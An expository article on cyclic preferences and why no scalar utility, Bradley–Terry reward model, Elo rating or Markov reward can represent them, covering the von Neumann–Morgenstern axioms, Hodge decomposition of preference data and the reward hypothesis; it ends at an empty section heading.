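# Cyclic preferences and the limits of scalar reward and expected utility

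## Preferences, utility and reward

An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, much as rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists mostly describe what an agent wants by giving each option a number, with larger numbers for the options it wants more. No set of numbers can represent cyclic preferences, and researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in this method or in the agent. The same disagreement arises in machine learning, where engineers train systems to maximize a single number, the reward.

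### Preference relations

A preference is a comparison, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it on this ground from notions like "good" or "desired", which evaluate one item at a time. A preference relation records, for each pair of options, which one the agent prefers or that it is indifferent between them. The agent may be a person, a group or a machine. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent, finding the two equally good. Weak preference, A ≽ B, covers both cases and means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. An agent that strictly prefers A to B does not also strictly prefer B to A. A cycle such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A satisfies this rule for every pair, so the problem appears only when all three options are considered together.

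Most theories require more of a preference relation than that, starting with completeness: for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Real people's preferences have gaps. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from finding the two equally bad. Other gaps are harmless, as when a shopper who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

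The other standard condition is transitivity. If an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, then it also weakly prefers A to C. In the running example, the agent prefers rock to scissors and scissors to paper, so transitivity requires it to weakly prefer rock to paper. Instead, it strictly prefers paper to rock. The agent has a preference between every pair of options, so its preferences are complete and violate only transitivity.

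Transitivity can also fail more quietly. Take a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbours and is indifferent between them, yet she strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference fails to carry along the row, but her strict preferences all point the same way, towards less sugar. A cycle in the sense that matters here has a strict preference at every step: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A. (The encyclopedia's definition is looser, and one strict preference anywhere in the loop is enough for it.)

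A full cycle of preferences can look reasonable. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. Boxes 1 and 2 differ for her only in the red ball, which is prettier in box 1. Boxes 2 and 3 differ only in the green ball, which is prettier in box 2. Boxes 3 and 1 differ only in the blue ball, which is prettier in box 3. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The example depends on the coffee-cup effect within each colour. She can tell the red ball in box 1 from the one in box 2, for instance, but can't tell either from the one in box 3. If she has to take one box home, she can't use these preferences to choose, because for every box there is another she would rather have.

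### From order to distance

A utility function assigns one real number to each option. It represents an agent's preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the agent considers A at least as good as B (A ≽ B). For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Utilities of this kind are ordinal, meaning they represent only the order of the options. That order is enough for making choices when outcomes are certain.

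Ordinal utilities are not enough to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of two prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, so the utilities still represent the same preferences among the prizes, but the averages become 3 and 5 and the second gamble looks better.

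Comparing gambles by their averages requires numbers whose distances are meaningful, as well as their order. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, worked out how to get such numbers from preferences using lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, the traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

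The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and the traveller's answers determine everything else. Utilities therefore can't show whether one traveller cares more than another. Two travellers may give identical answers even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The measurement above assumed that the traveller judges a lottery by its expected utility: the utility of each prize times its probability, added up. In symbols, a lottery L that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on has

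EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Why should anyone judge lotteries like that? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with four conditions on preferences over lotteries, none of which mentions utility.

The completeness and transitivity conditions already described also apply to lotteries. Completeness requires a traveller to prefer either a certain trip to Bangkok or a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, or to be indifferent between them. It rules out being unable to compare them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers Bangkok to the coin flip and the coin flip to Amsterdam, she also prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam.

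Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries ranked L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with that probability and N otherwise. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its chance. Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a minute chance that a car will kill them, even though they would say that no chance of dying is worth taking for ten dollars.

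Independence holds that if an agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M, it should keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery N. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains this with a coin toss. In terms of our running example, suppose the agent gets paper on heads, and on tails gets either rock or scissors, whichever it chose before seeing the coin. If the coin shows heads, the choice makes no difference. If it shows tails, an agent that prefers rock to scissors does better to have chosen rock, so it has no reason to choose scissors.

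Many people violate independence, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In a version of his example, they first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and 1 of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 and 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, and many now choose the larger prize. The second pair differs from the first only in that a 66-in-100 chance of $2,400, which both options shared, has become a 66-in-100 chance of nothing. Under independence, changing a shared part should not affect the choice. These choices are inconsistent with expected utility, but they do not form a cycle, and a person who makes them can still have transitive preferences.

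By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating expected utilities, as long as its preferences match those of someone who does.

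Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh also give a method for finding the utility function, which generalizes the traveller's procedure. It assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Every outcome in between gets the value p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. With rock, scissors and paper, the method cannot start because none of the three is best.

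### Reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent to make a series of decisions. The standard account is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the 2018 textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. States and actions can be long lists of sensor readings and motor commands, but the reward is always a single number, a scalar. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In another of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty cans around an office gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Whoever picked those numbers decided that one rescue is as bad as three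 cans are good, and a scalar reward needs some such exchange rate between cans and rescues.

The agent's way of behaving is its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy brings in a lot of reward over the long run, which may mean giving up some now for more later. Sutton and Barto measure this by the return, the sum of the rewards to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

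The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 every reward counts in full, however late it arrives, and at 0 only the next one counts. In between, later rewards count for less, and the discounted sum stays finite even if the task never ends, as long as the rewards stay within fixed bounds. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if the agent reaches it in fifteen steps and about 0.84 if it takes seventeen, so the agent prefers the quicker route.

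The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so one policy can lead to many histories. A policy's value is the average of their returns, weighted by probability. An exercise in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) has four possible histories with returns of 10, 5, −5 and 20. One policy produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a value of 11.5. Another produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives a value of 8.5. The first policy is better because its value is higher, and value is the only criterion for comparing them.

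Reinforcement learning maximises expected return, which Murphy calls an instance of maximising expected utility. In a given environment, each policy produces a lottery over histories, and the return of a history serves as its utility. Each policy therefore gets one number, its expected return, so any two policies can be compared and preferences among them cannot form a cycle. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be well thought of as maximising expected return.

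A chatbot's environment doesn't supply a reward for a good answer, so developers build a reward model to provide one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a scalar score. To train one, developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs a number, and adjust it until the answers that people chose tend to score higher, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being picked, and if one is a point higher, that answer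 has about a 73 per cent chance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model of this kind, built from a 72-billion-parameter language model, and its developers treat the score as a proxy for the quality of an answer.

Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers with high expected scores. The reward model learns from comparisons between answers, but it gives each answer a single score that doesn't depend on the alternative. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward model will still rank the three in order or give them equal scores.

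### Four views of the cycle

How much this matters depends on how one views cyclic preferences. The view that has long dominated economics is that they are irrational, partly because a trader could drain money from anyone who has them, so a theory loses nothing by excluding them. Others think cyclic preferences can be reasonable and that decision theory should allow them. Larry Temkin, for example, argues that different features may properly count in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars and safety between another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome replies that if the comparison changes something that matters about an option, the description of the option should include the change. On his view, the apparent cycle results from describing the options carelessly. People who work on human feedback don't need to settle this dispute, because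 a reward model learns from many people at once, and majority preferences can be cyclic even when each person's ranking is consistent. Much of the disagreement is about whether the cycles researchers observe in people and language models are real or just noise, and whether an agent has to be free of cycles to be highly capable.

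## Why no single score can reproduce a cycle

Suppose that some utility function u represents the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. The preferred option always has the higher number, so

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

and u(A) is greater than itself. No number is greater than itself, so there is no such function. The proof doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are, or on what rock, scissors and paper stand for.

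The argument uses only two facts about "greater than": if x is greater than y and y is greater than z, then x is greater than z, and nothing is greater than itself. It doesn't require adding scores or measuring the distance between them, so it also applies to more exotic scores that obey both facts. These include ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and number systems with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They also include lists of numbers in dictionary order, where the first entry decides and later entries only break ties (lexicographic preferences have this form).

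Giving each option several numbers can reproduce a cycle, but only if the rule for comparing options also changes. For example, rock could have the list (3, 1, 2), scissors (2, 3, 1) and paper (1, 2, 3), with the win going to the option that is higher in more places. Rock then beats scissors in the first and third places, scissors beats paper in the first and second, and paper beats rock in the second and third. The proof doesn't apply here because this rule breaks the first of the two facts.

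### Preferences without cycles

For a finite set of options, cycles are the only obstacle to scoring strict preferences. If there are no cycles, there is at least one option to which the agent prefers no other. Otherwise one could start at any option, move to one the agent prefers, then to one it prefers to that, and so on. With finitely many options, this walk must eventually return to an option already visited, which would complete a cycle.

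We put the unbeaten option first on a list and remove it from the set. The preferences among the remaining options have no cycles either, so one of those options is unbeaten by the others and goes second. Repeating this puts every option ahead of all those it beats. With n options, the first gets the score n, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1, so whenever one option is preferred to another, it has the higher score. For an agent whose only preferences are A ≻ B and B ≻ C, the list is A, B, C and the scores are 3, 2, 1.

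These scores may rank options that the agent doesn't. They put A above C even if the agent has no view about that pair, and they differ for neighbouring cups of coffee that the drinker in the previous section can't tell apart. A score that respects every strict preference requires only the absence of cycles, but one that is also equal for all options between which the agent is indifferent requires full transitivity. For infinite sets, the absence of cycles isn't always enough, since some lexicographic preferences have no cycles but can't be represented by a real-valued score.

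### Cycles in choice probabilities

People don't always make the same choice twice, and members of a group rarely all agree, so data on preferences usually come as percentages. Suppose people choose A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent of the time, and C over A 70 per cent of the time. In a model where the option with the higher score u is always the more likely choice, these percentages would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

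The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, makes a more exact claim. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Its formula is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If the probability of a choice is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are exactly u(A) − u(B). Going round the loop, they add up to

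(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0

If the log-odds of each preference equal the difference between two options' scores, the log-odds around a cycle of any length must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. A 70 per cent preference has odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of about 0.85. Three such preferences in a cycle sum to about 2.54, so no scores can produce these probabilities.

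Fitting the model to two of the three pairs and predicting the third also shows the conflict. If people choose A over B and B over C each 70 per cent of the time, multiplying the odds gives a prediction that they choose A over C about 84 per cent of the time. In the cycle, they choose A over C 30 per cent of the time.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved the converse, that some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities exactly if the log-odds sum to zero round every triple of options. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain the restriction by counting. A table of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 independent differences between scores. With three options there are three probabilities and two differences, and the remaining degree of freedom is the sum of the log-odds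 round the loop. With a hundred options there are 4,950 probabilities and 99 differences.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

A fitting algorithm will still return scores for cyclic data. It minimizes log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, averaged over all comparisons. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

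If each pair in the 70 per cent cycle is compared 100 times, each option wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins out of 200. Equal scores predict these totals and are the best fit. With equal scores, the model gives every choice a probability of 50 per cent, so its log loss is 0.693, the same as random guessing. Predicting each pair from its observed percentage would give a log loss of 0.611.

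Equal scores don't suggest that one option is more popular than another, but unequal sampling can produce scores that do. Suppose researchers compare A and B a thousand times, and each of the other pairs a hundred times as before. C still wins half its comparisons, but A now has many wins over B. The best fit puts A above C and C above B, with gaps of about 0.36. It predicts that people choose B over C 41 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 70 per cent, and its prediction for C over A is wrong by the same amount. If the researchers had sampled B and C most heavily instead, the order would have been B, A, C, and if they had sampled C and A most heavily, it would have been C, B, A. The order depends on which pair they sample most, even though people's preferences are the same in all three cases.

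This dependence on pairings is not limited to three options. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the log-odds fail to add up as the model assumes, at least two ways of pairing the options lead to different final scores. The proof uses the extreme case in which some pairs are never compared. If C is never compared with A, scores in the order A, B, C with gaps of 0.85 fit the remaining data perfectly. If A is never compared with B, the order B, C, A fits perfectly, and if B is never compared with C, the order C, A, B does. In each case, the one comparison that would reveal the cycle is missing. The paper also proves that the final scores are unique for any fixed pattern of pairings that connects all the options. Collecting more data with the same pattern therefore makes the scores more stable but no less dependent on the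 pairings.

### Splitting the table into two parts

The further the data are from fitting a single score, the more that score loses. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) measure this in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* by dividing a table of pairwise preferences into a part that comes from scores and a part that is cyclic. The method comes from the mathematics of flows. Water running downhill follows differences in height, while water in a whirlpool can circulate at a constant height. Any flow on a network of options is a sum of these kinds of movement.

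Suppose the log-odds for three options are 2 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. They sum to 4.5 around the loop. Dividing this sum evenly among the three comparisons gives each a circular part of 1.5. Subtracting that part leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These sum to zero, so they can be written as differences between scores, with B and C level and A 0.5 above both.

With more options and a full table, each option's score is the average of its log-odds against all the options, counting zero for itself. The differences between these scores make up the score part, and the remainder is circular. If some comparisons are missing, or some pairs have more data than others, Jiang and his colleagues find the scores by least squares, choosing those that minimize the total squared error.

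The score part and the circular part are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the log-odds. In the example, the squared log-odds sum to 7.25. The score part contributes 0.5 and the circular part 6.75, or 93 per cent. In the 70 per cent cycle, the circular part accounts for the whole sum. Jiang and colleagues propose reporting the size of the circular part with any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability".

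Preferences can be inconsistent among similar options without being inconsistent across the whole list. A group of gourmets might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking of such data reliably orders the two groups but not the items within them. Some loops are also too long to show up in any triangle of three options. If there are six options and many pairs have no data, every triangle that can be checked may be consistent while a loop through all six is not. If every pair has data, checking all the triangles is enough to rule out inconsistent loops.

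A large circular part does not prove that there is a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies a game with three players in which the first narrowly beats both of the others and the second beats the third by a wide margin. This gives a clear ranking with no cycle. But if the narrow wins are at 55 per cent and the wide one is at 95, the log-odds sum to 2.94 round the loop, more than in the 70 per cent cycle. The fitted scores also wrongly rank the second player first, because that player's many wins against the third count for more than a few losses to the first. For three options to form a cycle, the circular part has to outweigh any opposing score part on every edge of the loop, as it does in the example with 2, 1.5 and 1.

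The scores from this split also don't always match those from a Bradley–Terry fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that with win–loss data the fit shifts towards the nearest consistent probabilities, even when sampling is balanced. In the same example, B and C have equal scores in the split, but a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons puts B slightly above C, at −0.08 against −0.12, and reduces A's lead over both. Okahara et al. therefore estimate the scores and the circular part together, in a model that shrinks the circular part towards zero unless the data support it.

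### Cyclic games and cyclic preferences

Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example of a cycle, but playing it doesn't require cyclic preferences. A player can value a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, which is an ordinary scalar payoff. "Beats" is a cyclic relation between moves, and a player cares about moves only as ways to win.

Given a belief about the opponent, the moves have a consistent ranking. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, so its average payoff is 0.25. Rock averages 0, and scissors averages −0.25. The player therefore prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors, and paper to scissors, even though scissors beats paper. If the opponent plays all three equally often, every move averages 0 and the player is indifferent among them.

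Rock-paper-scissors involves a cyclic preference only if someone wants the winner of each pair for its own sake. A collector who would rather own the rock card than the scissors card, the scissors card than the paper card, and the paper card than the rock card has preferences that no score can represent. The same distinction applies in machine learning. Three chess programs may beat each other in a circle without anyone having cyclic preferences among them. A developer has such preferences if, given any two of the programs, they always want the one that beats the other.

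### Elo ratings

Developers do often choose between programs by their results against each other, and the standard summary of those results is a single number. The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players around 1960. After each game the loser gives points to the winner, and gives more if the result was unexpected. The predicted chance that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

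where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, on which a 70 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. Elo ratings therefore have the same trouble with cycles. If rock, scissors and paper were players, each would get the same rating, and the system would predict an even match between paper and rock, which paper wins every time.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the problem in real Go programs. They fitted Elo ratings to results among seven versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. Three of the eight programs form a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions, beats a version with a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version beats Zen, and Zen beats the value version.

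| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension in which each player has a rating r and two further numbers, c and d. The log-odds of player i beating player j are then

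rᵢ − rⱼ + (cᵢdⱼ − dᵢcⱼ)

The part in brackets belongs to the pair and is not a difference between two separate scores, so it needn't cancel round a loop. (It is a simple case of a two-argument utility.)

Bertrand and colleagues drop the rating and keep only the two extra numbers, which place each player at a point on a plane. The game is cyclic if the players surround the origin, and there is a ranking if they all lie to one side of it. Three points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 0.99 around the origin reproduce the 70 per cent cycle almost exactly. When there is a ranking, one can read the two numbers as a player's strength and consistency. A more consistent player beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones more reliably. This lets the method correctly rank the three players in their example, which Elo fails to do.

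They tested the method on human games, using more than 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of the strategy game StarCraft II. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the method found a pure ranking. The StarCraft II results were less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. But with only one pair of numbers per player, the method must describe the whole game as either a ranking or a cycle, except in borderline cases, so it would miss small cycles in a mostly ranked game. That may be why other research, cited in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), did find violations of transitivity in human chess.

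Ratings also depend on which other players are in the pool. Suppose a pool contains one rock, one paper and ten identical copies of scissors. Every pair plays equally often, and each winner in the cycle wins 70 per cent of the time. Rock usually beats ten of its eleven opponents, so it comes first. Paper usually loses to the ten scissors and comes last, although it beats rock 70 per cent of the time. Developers who train programs by copying and varying the successful ones could produce such a pool unintentionally.

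It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two language models' answers. For most of the sets, they fitted ratings to half of the games and checked whether adding these ratings as extra information improved predictions for the other half. If the model were right, these ratings would add nothing, because the difference between two players' scores would already contain everything relevant. The test rejected the model on all eight sets. Cycles can cause this failure, but so can strengths that are not additive, as in the three-player game above.

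Elo still often predicted results better than richer systems that can represent cycles. In tennis, its log loss (lower is better) was 0.624, against 0.637 for a system that gives each player several numbers and 0.682 for one that tracks every pair separately. Most tennis players meet few of the others, so the richer systems have too little data to learn from. The system with several numbers did better than Elo in the card game Hearthstone, where 27 types of deck played thousands of games each. It scored 0.685, while Elo scored 0.690, hardly better than random guessing. Chatbot Arena had even more data, with about 23,000 comparisons for each of its 129 language models, but Elo and the richer systems all scored about 0.661, so representing any cycles among those models did not improve the predictions.

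## What the reward hypothesis assumes, and which preferences each assumption rules out

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If he is right, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions on preferences and proves that the hypothesis holds for exactly the preferences that meet them. One condition is transitivity, which rules out cyclic preferences, but the conditions also rule out many preferences that have no cycles.

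### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action the agent takes in response. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines what histories the agent can bring about.

Each policy produces one lottery over histories of length 1, another over histories of length 2, and so on. The agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some length onwards, it always weakly prefers the first policy's lottery. A policy that starts badly can still be the better one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this definition "just one choice" among several, but it introduces no cycles. If the agent's preferences over histories are transitive, so are its preferences over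 policies, because transitivity applies at every length beyond the point where the comparisons have settled.

The paper lets the discount factor vary from one transition to the next. A constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a factor of 1 covers total and average reward, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode.

### Reward that depends on the whole history

Suppose the agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Then there is a utility function u on histories, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, and pay the agent

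r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

for each transition. This is the amount by which the latest step raised the utility of the history so far. Over three steps the rewards add up to

u(t₁) + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)] = u(t₁·t₂·t₃)

so the total reward always equals the utility of the whole history. The four axioms are therefore already enough for the reward hypothesis, as long as the reward may depend on everything that has happened. The drawback is that someone has to remember it all in order to calculate the reward.

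A reward that depends on history still can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose an episode can end with rock, scissors or paper, and the agent prefers the rock history to the scissors history, the scissors history to the paper history, and the paper history to the rock history. The formula for r(t; h) subtracts one utility from another, but no utility function represents these preferences. Any other history-dependent reward also fails because, however it distributes reward across steps, it gives each history one total, and three totals can't form a cycle in which each is higher than the next.

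We can still use reward to train an agent to make choices that look cyclic. If the agent sees which two cards are on offer, we can give it a reward of 1 for taking rock over scissors, scissors over paper, or paper over rock. This reward doesn't require memory. But taking paper when rock was available and taking paper when scissors was available are then different histories with different utilities, so the preferences over histories contain no cycle. Whether these are still the preferences we started with depends on how we should describe the options, which is the point Broome raises.

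### From histories to single steps

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. For each transition t there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two lotteries L and M over histories,

1/(1 + γ) (t·L) + γ/(1 + γ) M ∼ 1/(1 + γ) (t·M) + γ/(1 + γ) L

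Here t·L means going through t and then getting L. The axiom is easiest to understand when γ is 1, so that the agent compares two coin flips. One gives either "t, then L" or M, and the other gives either "t, then M" or L. Both flips give the same chances of t, L and M, and differ only in whether L or M is delayed by t. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two flips, even if it much prefers L to M.

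For other values of γ, replacing the lotteries by their expected utilities and rearranging gives

u(t·L) − u(t·M) = γ(t)[u(L) − u(M)]

so putting t in front of both lotteries multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). Now let M be the empty history, whose utility is 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the transition t alone. For any history h this becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying the equation again to h, and then to what remains of h, gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is the discounted return. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a return satisfy all five axioms. The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some Markov reward and some transition-dependent discount represent them. The reward is unique apart from its unit. Bowling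 and colleagues have published the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem also applies when a designer sets rewards for a separate agent. The preferences are then the designer's, over what she herself observes.

The paper's procedure for finding the reward starts by sorting outcomes from worst to best with merge sort, a standard algorithm. Sorting depends on transitivity. If the only outcomes are rock, scissors and paper, and the preferences among them form a cycle, merge sort returns an order after two comparisons. It never makes the third comparison, which would contradict that order, and the order it returns depends on how we first listed the options.

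Bowling and colleagues say something to support or qualify most of the standard axioms. They illustrate independence with coins that pay out fruit or chocolate, and they mention theories that do without completeness. But they defend transitivity only by asserting that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". If "coherent" means transitive, this is true by definition and gives no reason to reject cycles. They also assume rationality when they reply to psychologists' evidence of human irrationality. They distinguish people's goals from their behaviour, and say that the theorem rests on the assumption that people can express their goals rationally. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a cyclic preference could be a legitimate goal.

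### Continuity and absolute priorities

The theorem holds in both directions, so Markov reward cannot express preferences that violate even one of the axioms. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an agent that considers any chance of a particular unsafe outcome worse than every safe lottery. Between equally safe options, the agent prefers the one with the higher return.

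Suppose an agent prefers a good safe outcome to a dull safe one, but prefers the dull one to any gamble with a chance of an unsafe outcome. Continuity requires some mixture of the good and unsafe outcomes to be exactly as good as the dull one. No such mixture exists, because any chance of the unsafe outcome makes the mixture worse than the dull one, and with no such chance it is better. A large penalty doesn't reproduce these preferences. If the good outcome is worth 1, the dull one 0 and the unsafe one −1,000,000, the agent will accept a one-in-two-million chance of the unsafe outcome to get the good one.

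Preferences like this are lexicographic, with safety as the first entry and return as the second. A single score can represent a finite list of options in dictionary order, but it can't represent the dictionary order of all points (x, y) on a plane. Suppose some utility function u did. For every x, (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there is a gap between their utilities. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because if x′ is larger than x, even (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1). Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each real number x could be matched with a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so no such u exists.

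In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed how to represent preferences that satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity. Each outcome gets a vector, or list of numbers, and the agent compares expected vectors in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequential decisions, with a vector as the reward and a matrix as the discount. For a single unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The first measures the chance of staying safe, and the second measures the ordinary return, which matters only when the chances of safety are equal. With suitable discounting, one fixed rule for choosing actions is still best from every starting state, as with scalar reward. They acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs at all may be uncommon in practice.

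### Completeness and incomparable options

A reward function ranks any two histories or ties them, so it can't represent the preferences of an agent that can't compare some of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of walking on the beach and eating breakfast, which may have no common measure. Some philosophers think the same of values like happiness and justice.

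Giving incomparable options equal scores doesn't work. Suppose someone can't compare the walk with the breakfast, or with the same breakfast plus a biscuit, but prefers the breakfast with the biscuit. Both breakfasts would then have the same score as the walk, and therefore the same score as each other, even though the person prefers one of them.

One way to represent incomplete preferences is to use several utility functions and say that the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. This can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it still rules out cycles, because if every function puts rock above scissors and scissors above paper, then every function also puts rock above paper.

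### Independence and the spread of results

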